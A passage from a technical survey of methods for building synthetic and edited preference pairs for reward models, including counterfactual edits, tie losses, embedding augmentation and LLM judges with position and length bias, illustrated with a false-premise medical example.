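The results conflict with those of Pace and colleagues, who found that best-and-worst pairs improved reward models more than opposite instructions did. Each team wrote its own version of the other methods. Shen and colleagues also used a large model, PaLM 2-L, to generate their data, so their best-and-worst pairs may have lost the advantage of being on-policy. Neither ranking alone is a good basis for choosing a method.

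Shen and colleagues offer a way to measure how unusual the generated pairs are. If the labels are correct, training on synthetic pairs amounts to training on ordinary samples with each pair weighted by some factor β. For a first answer a and a second answer b to prompt x, this is

β = P(b | x, a, instruction) / P(b | x)

The numerator is the probability that the model writes b after seeing a and the instruction to improve or worsen it. The denominator is the probability that it writes b from the prompt alone. A value of 1 means that the instruction did not change the probability of b. Opposite instructions steer both answers, so β is then the product of two similar ratios, one for each answer. The measured median was closer to 1 for pairs with the preference fixed first.

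The assumption about labels is generous. When Shen and colleagues had a judge check the pairs, it disagreed with the labels on about 25% of them, compared with under 5% for pairs made with opposite instructions. Yet keeping the disputed pairs in training lowered the question-answering score by only about half a point, so either the judge was wrong about many of them or the reward model tolerated the noise. The chosen answers still tended to be longer than the rejected ones, although the length ratios were closer to those in human data than with opposite instructions.

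A team that already has good hand-written answers could use a variation from Shen and colleagues, who took an existing reference answer as the chosen one and generated only a worse version. This raised accuracy to 68.8% on question answering and 79.3% on Reddit summaries, but lowered it slightly on a third dataset. The reward model might easily tell the answers apart by their source, because every chosen answer comes from a person and every rejected one from a machine.

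Written rules can also specify more than two levels of quality. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write several answers to requests that a chatbot should refuse. One was an ideal refusal, others had faults such as a judgmental tone, and one supplied the forbidden content. Each answer was labeled with the quality level the model had been asked to produce. Automatic checks confirmed that the answers had the intended traits, and the model replaced any that did not. The researchers used these answers to set the weights in a simple formula that combines the results of rule checks, then added the formula's score to that of an ordinary reward model.

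For the flu question, the levels might be a correction with useful advice, a correction that scolds the user, and an answer that accepts the premise. The middle level helps the reward model distinguish correcting people from being rude to them. Repetition is the likely artefact, since hundreds of ideal answers may open with the same phrase if the rules require a brief correction followed by advice. These answers may also differ more from the policy's own answers than ordinary samples do, because the instructions determine so much of their content.

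### Changing embeddings instead of text

LENS, the method in *Limited Preference Data?*, generates new embeddings instead of writing new answers. A language model first turns each prompt and answer into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. A small network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and to rebuild the original from them. LENS adds a little random noise to the 16 numbers, keeps the more probable results and expands them back to 4,096. Each new embedding keeps the "chosen" or "rejected" label of the answer it came from. The reward model is another small network that scores embeddings.

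The researchers started with 1,000 human pairs and expanded them to eight times as many. They used each reward model to pick the best of 16 answers, which a stronger "gold" reward model scored. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, LENS raised the average gold score from 1.43 to 2.20, while the best text method raised it from 1.49 to 1.93. On Reddit summaries, LENS raised it from 0.78 to 1.48 and the best text method from 0.69 to 1.23. That text method used labels from a reward model trained on more than 100,000 human pairs, so poor labels are an unlikely reason for its lower scores.

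Generating the new examples took 0.2 hours instead of 3.6, which is 18 times as fast. The whole process took 0.4 hours instead of 5.2, which is 13 times as fast. The network that generates the variations has only half a million parameters, but LENS still needs an 8-billion-parameter language model to produce the embeddings.

The theory behind LENS is less convincing because its proof contains an error. The proof requires N^0.24 to be less than 2.73, where N is the number of original pairs, and this holds only when N is below about 66. The researchers instead conclude that N must be above about 66, and so estimate that LENS can help any team with at least that many pairs. Their experiments don't depend on this step. Fourfold augmentation improved results at every size they tried, from 100 pairs to 50,000. With 100 pairs, the gold score rose from 0.68 to 0.93.

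The main drawback is that nobody can read the new examples, because LENS produces lists of numbers and can't turn them back into sentences. If a variation on the flu correction no longer corrects anything, neither a person nor a judge can tell by reading it. The researchers checked the preference order indirectly with a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs and found that 93.9% of the synthetic pairs kept it, but a team with only 300 pairs has no such model. Because the variations stay close to the original embeddings, they also inherit the seeds' shortcuts and are only as on-policy as the seeds were, and they can't supply questions about a new subject.

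| Method | Source of the label | Likely artefact | On-policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of many samples | A first reward model | That model's shortcuts, exaggerated | Yes |
| Opposite instructions | The instruction | Differences in length, tone and effort | Partly; the rejected answer least |
| Stronger and weaker models | An assumption about the models | Each model's style and usual length | Only if one of them is the policy |
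| Preference fixed first | The choice of "better" or "worse" | Longer chosen answers; traces of rewriting | The first answer can be; the second less so |
| Levels from written rules | The level requested | Stock phrases | Partly |
| Changed embeddings | The original pair | The seeds' shortcuts, in unreadable form | As much as the seeds |

### Pairs that are too easy

A reward model that learns its training pairs very quickly may be relying on a cue simpler than quality. In *CHIMED-GPT*, Tian, Gan and colleagues (2023) came across this while building a Chinese medical chatbot. For each of 4,000 questions, they used a doctor's answer as the chosen one and an answer from BenTsao, an earlier medical language model, as the rejected one. After about 200 training steps, the reward model ordered 98% of the validation pairs correctly. By contrast, the reward models that Pace and colleagues trained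 on human comparisons of summaries reached little more than 70%.

Tian and colleagues call this overfitting, but the 98% was for pairs held out from training, where an overfitted model would do worse. It seems more likely that doctors and BenTsao write so differently that the model can pick the preferred answer from style alone. Splitting the data properly doesn't reveal this, because the training and validation pairs contain the same difference in style.

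Easy pairs also stop being useful early in training, because a pair has almost no effect once the reward model gives its two answers very different scores. If length or style produces that gap, the model will probably learn little about medicine from the pair.

Tian and colleagues made the task harder by adding answers from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They ranked the doctor's answer first, then those of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and BenTsao, and trained on each neighbouring pair. Accuracy fell, which they take as a sign that the model was learning from more challenging data. They may be right, but they assumed the ranking without checking individual answers, and wrong labels would also lower accuracy. The LENS experiments provide some separate evidence against very wide gaps between chosen and rejected answers. Forcing their embeddings too far apart made the reward model worse, and the LENS researchers suspect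 that the pairs had become too easy.

The team in the illustration uses opposite instructions because it has too few pairs to train a reliable first reward model, and because a model's size is a poor predictor of how it handles false premises. The team writes two versions of each prompt, a favourable one to get an answer that follows its written rule and an unfavourable one to get an answer that breaks it. This gives one pair per prompt, or 2,400 synthetic pairs in total.

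One of the generated prompts is "Which antifungal cream works fastest on a cold sore?" The chosen answer reads: "Antifungal creams won't help, because a virus causes cold sores, not a fungus. An antiviral cream such as aciclovir can shorten an outbreak slightly if you start it at the first tingle. Try not to touch the sore, and wash your hands if you do. If it hasn't started to heal within ten days, it's a good idea to see a doctor." The rejected answer reads: "Clotrimazole works fastest. Put it on twice a day."

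The label is right, but the chosen answer has 62 words and the rejected one has nine. The chosen answer also mentions a doctor and gives general advice on hygiene. A reward model could rank this pair correctly from length or the phrase "see a doctor" alone, without having learned anything about viruses.

The prompts with true premises do not solve this problem, because the generator still makes the better answer more thorough. Asked about strep throat, it may write a careful paragraph on the usual course of antibiotics for the chosen answer and "Antibiotics don't work on sore throats" for the rejected one, so the chosen answer is again the longer one. The team can ask for about 50 words in both versions of the prompt, which should remove most of the length difference but may leave the differences in tone and thoroughness. To remove those, the team needs pairs in which the two answers are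 nearly the same text, with small edits to one of them.

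## Editing answers to separate quality from style

In the cold sore pair, the correct answer is also 53 words longer. A small calculation shows how a reward model can give length part of the credit. Suppose it scores every answer as

r = a · c + b · s

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is the answer's length in units of 53 words, and a and b are weights that training adjusts. The two answers differ by one unit of c and one unit of s, so the gap between their scores is a + b, and the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on that sum. Weights of a = 2 and b = 0 fit the pair exactly as well as a = 0 and b = 2. If both start at zero, every training step raises them by the same amount, and length ends up with half the credit. A wrong answer more than 53 words longer than a correct one would then outscore it.

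Real datasets include some pairs in which the shorter answer wins, and these lower b, though not always to zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) identify two reasons a shortcut gains weight. It may predict the winner directly, or it may correlate with a real difference in quality and receive some of the weight that quality should get. Both effects depend on the kinds of pairs in the dataset, so adding more pairs of the same kinds doesn't change them.

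Editing answers can produce two kinds of training pair. A counterfactual pair consists of an answer and an edited copy that differs, as far as possible, in only one chosen respect. If the copy is wrong but just as long, the gap between their rewards is a, the part due to correctness, so training on the pair can only raise a. A tie pair consists of two answers that the reward model should score equally, such as a long and a short version of the same correct answer. The gap is then b, the part due to length, and training pushes b towards zero.

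### A loss for ties

The Bradley-Terry loss needs a winner, so tie pairs need a loss of their own. Moya and colleagues use

tie loss = −½ · [ln sigmoid(g) + ln sigmoid(−g)]

where g is the gap between the two scores. This is the average of two ordinary losses, one with the first answer marked as better and one with the second. Writing p for sigmoid(g), and using the fact that sigmoid(−g) = 1 − p, the loss becomes −½ · ln[p(1 − p)]. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, which happens when g = 0, so the loss is smallest when the scores are equal. Its value there is ln 2, or 0.69. At a gap of 2 it is 1.13.

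The slope of the loss is ½ · tanh(g/2), where g is the gap between the two scores and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. When the scores are equal, the slope is zero, so a tie the reward model already scores correctly has no effect on training. For large gaps, the slope approaches ½ in size, which stops one badly scored tie from dominating a training step.

### Re-pairing answers with other prompts

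The method that takes the least work to build such pairs is RRM, from 2024, which moves existing answers between prompts without editing them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how RRM pairs an answer written for the prompt with an answer to some other prompt, and marks the first as better. RRM also pairs two answers that both belong to other prompts, and marks them as tied. For a prompt about flu, the flu correction would beat a long, polished answer about removing a stripped screw, and two answers about screws would tie.

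A reward model that scored length or polish regardless of the prompt would get many of these pairs wrong. But training on them teaches the model little beyond relevance. Both answers to the flu question are about antibiotics, so re-pairing can't teach the model which one is right.

### Crome: editing one quality at a time

Srivastava and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, built a method called Crome that does try to teach what makes an answer right. It starts from the idea that developers can usually name the qualities they care about but cannot list every shortcut a reward model might find. Crome therefore edits only the qualities:

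1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question with its two answers and names five attributes that matter for that question. It also lists what raises or lowers each one.
2. It rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute at a time, and the chosen answer to worsen one attribute at a time. Each rewrite forms a pair with its original, and the direction of the edit sets the label.
3. A verification prompt asks whether the attribute changed noticeably and everything else stayed the same. Rewrites that fail drop out.
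4. Two answers to the same question, original or edited, go under an unrelated question and become a tie.
5. A plain reward model, trained only on the original pairs, filters the results.

The filter is meant to focus training on examples that the plain model predicts poorly. It keeps an example if |p − t| > 0.2, where p is the probability that the plain model gives to one of the two orders and t is the label (1 or 0 for a preference, 0.5 for a tie). This means it keeps a preference pair if the model gives the right order a probability below 0.8, and a tie if the model gives either order a probability above 0.7.

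The original data were about 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Crome generated roughly ten edited pairs and one tie for each. After verification and filtering, the training set was about 3.5 times its original size, which means that only about 2.5 of every 11 generated examples survived. The final reward model minimises the ordinary loss on the original and edited pairs plus the tie loss on the ties, with equal weight. (The main formula in Srivastava and colleagues' paper gives the tie term an extra minus sign, which would push tied scores apart. Anyone implementing Crome should use the form above.)

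The filter tends to keep wrongly labelled pairs, because a wrong label also makes the plain model disagree. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 edited pairs have the wrong label, and that the filter removes 70% of the correctly labelled pairs but only 10% of the wrongly labelled ones. That leaves 285 correct pairs and 45 wrong ones, so label noise rises from 5% to almost 14%. How well the filter works therefore depends on how well the check before it catches wrong labels.

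### What Crome gained and where it fell behind

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a plain reward model and RRM. They used RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in four categories, and reWordBench, which rewords those pairs in ways meant to keep their meaning. The table gives percentage accuracy for scalar reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward model | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | reWordBench |
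|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 79.1 | 61.5 |
| RRM | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 83.5 | 65.7 |
| Crome | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 85.5 | 69.8 |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM comes from safety, and on harder chat it is 3.3 points behind. Srivastava and colleagues trained six versions, using three base models and two kinds of reward model, a scalar model and one that reads both answers together and picks one. Crome had the higher average in all six, but it trailed RRM on harder chat in three and, by at most about two points, on ordinary chat in five. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, Crome scored 74.0% and the plain model 74.6%. A small loss there is unsurprising because shortcuts still predict the winner in data from the same source.

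The reward models that read both answers together did better still, with a RewardBench average of 87.8% for Crome and 82.5% for RRM. Part of Crome's lead probably comes from Gemini, because every edit carries some of Gemini's knowledge about what is accurate or safe, whereas RRM only rearranges existing text. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B did the editing, Crome's average fell to 85.2%, which halved its lead. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the method itself matters, which seems fair.

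They also used these reward models for best-of-N. With 32 answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 45% of the time and RRM's 22% of the time, and the rest were ties. But as N rose from 2 to 32, the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer went from about 32% to 39% with Crome and from about 33% to 42% with the plain model. The increase was smaller with Crome, but something in the harmful answers still raised its scores.

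### Which ties help

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome without ties and with several kinds of tie. One kind uses the unrelated questions described above. Another pairs an answer with its paraphrase. A third rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one in content while keeping its own style, then ties it with the chosen answer. Every version with ties beat the version without them on both RewardBench and reWordBench. Ties under unrelated questions had the best RewardBench average, and ties with matched content had the best reWordBench result.

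Unrelated questions have a practical advantage because they require no editing. Paraphrasing can accidentally change the meaning, and the researchers rarely managed to match the content of two answers perfectly.

But a tie between answers paired with an unrelated question shows a reward model only that style does not matter when both answers are useless. Srivastava and colleagues similarly say that these ties teach the model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. A model could score every such tie correctly and still prefer the longer of two relevant answers. Ties with matched content rule this out because both answers are relevant and good, which may be why these ties did best on reworded pairs.

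### Whether an edit changes only one thing

Counterfactual pairs work as intended only if the edit changes the chosen quality and leaves the shortcuts alone. The one example that Srivastava and colleagues print in full shows how easily an edit can fail to do this. The question asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming, and the rejected answer describes them in 49 words. To improve its accuracy, Gemini added that greenhouse gases trap heat and that darker surfaces absorb more sunlight, along with a sentence about evaporation, which lengthened the descriptions to 87 words. It also removed a reference to a table that did not exist. The edit still passed the verification prompt as a change in accuracy alone.

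For the reward model, this pair has the same flaw as the cold sore pair, because the more accurate answer is again the longer one. Making an answer worse caused less trouble, because replacing a claim keeps the length about the same, whereas adding a missing explanation nearly always makes the answer longer. To make the chosen answer less accurate, Gemini replaced the statement that the gases trap heat with one that they "make the sky brighter".

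Another edit padded the chosen answer to make it less concise. The added text includes the claim that clearing trees causes warming because the sunlight "is reflected back", which contradicts the sentence before it. The edit therefore lowered accuracy as well as conciseness, and it also passed.

The choice of attributes can also cause problems. For this question, Gemini named accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Format is a fair measure of quality when a user asks for a table. But if Gemini also names it for questions where format doesn't affect quality, Crome will train the reward model to use format as a shortcut.

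Srivastava and colleagues prove a result that sounds reassuring. In a simplified reward model with k qualities, ℓ shortcuts and m edited examples, the error in the learned weights is roughly proportional to

1/k + √(ln(k + ℓ)/m)

Even a thousandfold increase in the number of shortcuts would raise this only slightly. However, the proof assumes that editing a quality never changes a shortcut. The researchers themselves justify using ties by arguing that edits do change some shortcuts, so the proof covers only the ideal case.

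### A separate auditor

A different model can check the edits to catch bad ones. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., 2026) applies this to judges that read a single answer and decide whether it meets a criterion, such as being free of hallucinations. For each labelled answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two answers in both orders and had to pick the right one each time. If it failed, DeepSeek-V3.2 tried again, up to a fixed limit.

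Judging by the sizes of the training sets, the auditor eventually accepted a pair for 85–99% of the answers, depending on the criterion. Zangooei and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on both the single answers and the pairs, with a separate version for each of six criteria. The average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 87.9 with single answers alone to 90.4. The score for hallucination rose the most, by 4.7 points. The score for leaking unsafe content rose by about one point, no more than the variation between runs.

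Training on the pairs alone gave 75.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.5. Learning which of two answers is better does not give a judge a threshold for which answers are acceptable. Scalar reward models avoid this problem in training because they only need to rank answers. The combined training also used about twice as many examples as training on single answers, and it was not compared with adding an equal number of single answers, so some of the 2.5 points may come from the additional training.

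The auditor was asked only which answer meets the criterion, not whether anything else had changed. Zangooei and colleagues describe their pairs as alike in style, length and topic, but the answers in their own example differ in tone and length. The question is how to pickpocket a stranger. The original answer gives 33 words of vague instructions, and the new one is a 48-word first-person refusal that condemns the act and offers help with something else. A judge could learn from this pair to recognise the tone of a refusal without learning what makes instructions harmful.

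### Removing known shortcuts by rule

A team that already knows which shortcuts it is worried about can edit those features of an answer directly and leave the content alone. *DynaCF* does this with fixed rules instead of a language model. They strip headings and bullets, delete repeated sentences and filler, shorten a chosen answer that is much longer than the rejected one, and replace flattering or overconfident phrases with neutral ones. For mathematics and code, the edited answer must also keep every number.

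The edited answers do not become training pairs. During training, the current reward model scores each chosen answer before and after editing. The average change in the gap to the rejected answer, plus a penalty if the order flips, gives a sensitivity s. The original pair then counts in training with weight

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

If removing the bullets reduces the gap from 1.5 to 0.9 without flipping the order, s is 0.6 and the pair gets 40% of its usual weight. The reward model therefore learns less from pairs it currently ranks by presentation.

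On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model from 69.0% to 73.1%. On the hardest pairs, its accuracy rose from 41.3%, which is worse than chance, to 50.0%, which only matches chance. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 49.8% to 54.4% on the same pairs. Computing the sensitivities only once, before training, gave an overall accuracy of 66.4%, below the plain model's 69.0%, because the reward model had not yet learned the shortcuts that the edits were supposed to expose.

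The researchers also tried training on the edited answers, pairing each with the original rejected answer. Overall accuracy fell from 73.1% to 72.6% when these pairs had a small weight, and to 71.8% when they had a larger one. This is some evidence for using edits only as a test, but weak evidence against tie pairs, because none of the pairs trained the reward model to score an answer and its edited copy equally.

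Fixed rules are predictable, but the checks on them are crude. For ordinary prompts, *DynaCF* accepts an edit if at least 55% of the words overlap with the original. A careless shortening of the 38-word flu correction could delete the first two sentences, which correct the false premise, and still keep 22 words, or 58%. Changing "won't" to "will" would keep 97%. When a preference depends on a single claim, someone has to check the claim itself.

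Rules also address only the shortcuts that somebody has thought of. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, make this objection to earlier methods that penalise length or other named features. They instead split the reward model's internal representation so that the score depends on only one part. A reward model that can no longer use length may also start to rely on another shortcut.

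### Choosing which ties to train on

Edited ties are easy to produce in bulk, but many are useless for training because the reward model already scores both answers equally. Moya and colleagues first train a model on the ordinary pairs, then use it to score every candidate tie and keep only those with the largest gaps between the two answers' scores.

The slope of the tie loss explains part of this. A wider gap gives a stronger push. The push must also go in a useful direction, which is harder to measure. For a simplified model in which the differences between tied answers follow a normal distribution, Moya and colleagues prove that a tie's expected benefit is proportional to

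g · tanh(g/2)

This grows with the gap between the scores, whichever answer scores higher, so ranking ties by gap is the best possible method using scores alone.

Most of their experiments trained policies with DPO, so they measure the implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model had to recommend the better of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined the right choice, apart from some random variation. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, correlated with better hotels in training and with worse ones in the test. The tied pairs differed only in those seven details. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen by gap and 74.6% with 500 chosen at random. It was also higher with 300 ties chosen by gap than with 750 chosen at random.

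In a second task, the safer of two answers usually had more emojis in the training data and fewer in the test data. Each tie paired a safe answer with a copy of it without emojis. Accuracy was 68.4% with 500 chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones. A small neural reward model trained on artificial data gained about 7.5 points from the same method.

In all these tasks, the researchers knew the shortcut and could remove it cleanly. When a language model edits the text, a wide gap may mean that the reward model is using a shortcut, or that the edit damaged the answer and the pair is not a tie. Picking the pairs with the widest gaps would therefore collect failed edits along with useful ones. Moya and colleagues leave open how to build reliable ties, so a team using their method should read the top-ranked ties before training on them.

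### Measuring fit to the prompt instead of editing

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, avoid edited training pairs altogether. They train a small decoder to reconstruct a prompt's embedding from an answer. Each of 20,000 training prompts has four answers by different writers, so the decoder has to rely on what the answers share, which is mostly the subject, and to ignore individual style. The reconstruction error e then measures how well an answer fits its prompt, with lower values meaning a better fit. It enters the reward model's loss as

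loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + k · [e(chosen) − e(rejected)])

where k sets its strength. When the chosen answer fits the prompt better than the rejected one, the added term is negative, the loss is larger and the pair has more effect on training. When it fits worse, the pair has less effect.

With Gemma-2-9B, the new reward model was 86.8% accurate across all RewardBench pairs, compared with 83.2% for a plain reward model and 85.9% for the researchers' own version of RRM. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, RRM was more accurate than the new model, at 75.5% to 74.5%. Lu and colleagues also rewrote answers to make them longer or shorter with the same content. The plain 9-billion-parameter model split 25 to 75 between the two versions, a strong bias, while the new one split 48 to 52.

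How well an answer fits the prompt is not a reliable sign of whether it is safe. The new model scored 88.2% on safety pairs, compared with 89.7% for the plain one. Lu and colleagues point out that a refusal can look off-topic next to an answer that does what the user asked. They switch the extra term off when the chosen answer fits the prompt much worse than the rejected one, but this helps only partly. RRM scored lower still, at 81.0%, perhaps because it also rewards relevance.

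False premises raise the same difficulty. If a question asks how long a course of antibiotics should last, "Most courses run five to seven days" fits it at least as well as an answer that corrects the premise. The decoder's error also doesn't separate good answers from bad ones, since the chosen answer had the lower error in only 49% of pairs. The team in the illustration would gain little from using the decoder and might lose some of the preference it wants to teach.

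### Edited pairs for the illustration

The team adds one counterfactual pair for each of its 2,400 prompts. For half of them, the generator takes the better answer and makes it wrong by swapping claims. The edited cold sore answer begins, "Antifungal creams will help, because a fungus causes cold sores, not a virus. An antifungal cream such as clotrimazole can shorten an outbreak slightly if you start it at the first tingle." The rest, including the advice to see a doctor, is unchanged. The two versions differ by five words and are both 62 words long, so neither length nor caution can explain the label.

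If every edited copy were the worse answer, the reward model might learn to recognise the generator's editing. For the other half of the prompts, the generator therefore corrects the worse answer. This is riskier because correcting a mistake can also change the style. Told to correct "Clotrimazole works fastest. Put it on twice a day", the generator might write, "Clotrimazole treats fungal infections, but a virus causes cold sores, so it won't help. An antiviral cream such as aciclovir may shorten the outbreak if you start it early." This removes the mistake but lengthens the answer from nine words to 29. With a strict word limit, the generator could write, "No antifungal will help. A virus causes cold sores", which also has nine words.

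These edits could introduce a new shortcut, since corrections of false premises tend to contain "no" or "won't". Prompts with true premises counter this because their wrong answers are the ones that deny something, for example that antibiotics work on strep throat. The team has to balance the two kinds of prompt, or the reward model will learn to give higher scores to answers that deny something.

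The team leaves tie pairs until the existing pairs have been checked. It can then make ties by attaching both answers from a pair that passes to a prompt on a distant subject, such as tax or plumbing. Another medical prompt would be risky, because one of the answers might be partly relevant to it. For now, the team has 4,800 candidate pairs, 2,400 from editing and 2,400 from opposite instructions. Their labels still rest on the assumption that the generator followed its instructions.

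## Labelling pairs and adding written reasons

A judge can check the labels of the 4,800 candidate pairs in the illustration. It can also label unlabelled pairs, such as two ordinary samples from the same policy.

### How a judge labels a pair

The method goes back to Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They sampled two responses to each harmful prompt and asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which was better according to a given principle. They wrote about ten principles, which they say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. The model's answers replaced human labels for harmlessness, while people still labelled helpfulness, and they trained a single preference model on both. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness.

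Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, turned this into a general procedure and compared it with human labelling:

1. Give the judge instructions, the prompt and both answers, and ask it to explain which answer is better.
2. Add the explanation to the judge's context and read off the probabilities it gives to "1" and "2" as the next token.
3. Repeat with the answers in the opposite order and average the two results.

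The outcome is a soft label, such as 0.9 for one answer and 0.1 for the other. A hard label would round this to 1 and 0. For a soft label q, the loss is

loss = −q · ln sigmoid(g) − (1 − q) · ln sigmoid(−g)

where g is the first answer's score minus the second's. With q = 1 this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which always pushes the gap wider. With q = 0.9 the loss is lowest at g = ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and training pulls a wider gap back. With q = 0.5 it becomes the loss for tie pairs. Soft labels therefore limit the damage from doubtful verdicts, but only if the judge's probabilities reflect how often it is right. A judge that has just written a paragraph in favour of one answer will probably give that answer a probability near 1, whether or not the paragraph is correct.

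Lee and colleagues found that asking the judge for an explanation usually improved its agreement with people by one or two points. Adding examples to the judge's context helped less reliably. Two examples raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4% to 72.1%, but eight examples lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%. Lee and colleagues used the same examples for every pair, whereas some later methods show the judge human-labelled pairs similar to the one it is judging.

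### How often judges agree with people

The table gives Lee and colleagues' results with PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The last two columns show how often reward models trained on human labels or judge labels picked the answer people preferred in held-out pairs.

| Task | Judge's agreement with people | Reward model, human labels | Reward model, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 78.0% | 79.3% | 74.2% |
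| Helpfulness | 69.1% | 76.0% | 67.8% |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 72.1% | 69.7% |

Human labels produced a more accurate reward model than the language model judge's labels on every task, though the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels. When people evaluated the policies trained with these reward models, they preferred the two summarisers equally often. They rated 88% of responses from the policy trained on the judge's labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that labelling a pair cost $0.06 with the judge and $0.67 with a person, at 2023 prices.

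The 78% on summaries is not comparable with the 73–77% agreement among human labellers of the same dataset, because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident.

Labels that agreed more often with people did not always produce a more accurate reward model. Labels from a short prompt without explanations agreed with people 76.1% of the time, and the reward model trained on them reached 77.9% accuracy. Labels from a detailed prompt with explanations agreed 78.0% of the time, but their reward model reached only 74.2%. But people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the less accurate reward model 59% of the time. The first reward model may have been more accurate because labels given without an explanation are softer, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

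Judges from 2025 and 2026 are far stronger than PaLM 2, but their agreement with people still depends heavily on which pairs they judge. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both score about 95% on RewardBench, but 69.0% and 76.4% on PPE, which mixes human preference votes with exam and coding questions. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller open models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, on everyday human preferences, using the human-labelled comparisons in HelpSteer3. Without special training, the models agreed with the labels 71–72% of the time. Some of the shortfall must come from the labels, since people disagree about many pairs.

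### Position and length

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 did so for 56%. In these cases, the large model mostly favoured the first position, while the smaller models mostly favoured the second.

Evidence on position bias in newer judges is mixed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that it has almost disappeared from the 2026 judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found more bias in a test where four judges each had to pick a winner in 1,200 pairs. GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position in both orders for 24% of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 53%, about the 50% expected from random choice. Both are 2025 models,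 which may explain part of the disagreement between the papers. *BayesJudge* (2026) also finds large differences between judges on summaries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference for either position. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs, choosing the second position both times in 794 of them and the first both times in only one. A team therefore has to measure position bias in its own judge, on the kind of pairs it plans to label.

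Swapping the order works against position bias but not length bias. Suppose the judge's log-odds of choosing answer A, meaning ln[P/(1 − P)], are

q + p + b when A comes first, and q − p + b when A comes second

where q is how much better A really is, p is the bonus for coming first, and b is the bonus for A's extra length. The average is q + b, so p has gone and b remains. (Averaging probabilities, as Lee and colleagues did, cancels p only approximately.) If q is −0.5, p is 0.3 and b is 1, the log-odds are 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other. The judge chooses A both times, although A is worse.

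*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) points out that swapping the order of two answers reveals the position effect because the answers themselves stay the same. Length is part of the answer, so the verdicts alone cannot separate its effect from that of quality, and any correction for length rests on an assumption. This matters for current judges because *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found a verbosity bias in all five of the 2026 judges it tested.

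Telling the judge to ignore length is not enough to stop it from favouring answers that cover more. The standard prompt that Zhang and colleagues used to collect explanations tells the judge not to consider length. In one of their examples, a chemistry question asks which of several reactions is most likely. One answer picks the right reaction, and the other works through more of the options but picks a wrong one. With ordinary reasoning, the judge chose the second answer and praised it for analysing multiple options. The judge chose correctly when it solved the problem itself first.

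The team in the illustration can measure length bias by giving the judge a long and a short version of the same correct answer and counting how often it picks the long one. The team can also have the judge check whether the question's premise is true before comparing the answers, much as Zhang and colleagues had their judge solve the problem first.

### Consistent verdicts and correct ones

A judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) separates a judge's agreement with itself from its agreement with other judges. Neither establishes validity, which is agreement with the preference the team wants to teach. *DIAL* (2026) likewise treats order effects and the match with human preferences as separate problems, and uses human comparisons for the second.

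Allowing ties makes consistency even easier to misread, because a judge that answered "equal" for every pair would be perfectly consistent without producing any preference labels. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* therefore counts pairs with the same winner in both orders separately from pairs with a tie in both.

Repeated votes help only with errors that vary from one vote to the next. If a judge had an independent 80% chance of being right each time, the majority of five votes would be right 94% of the time. If it instead misunderstood the same 20% of pairs every time, the majority would still be right only 80% of the time.

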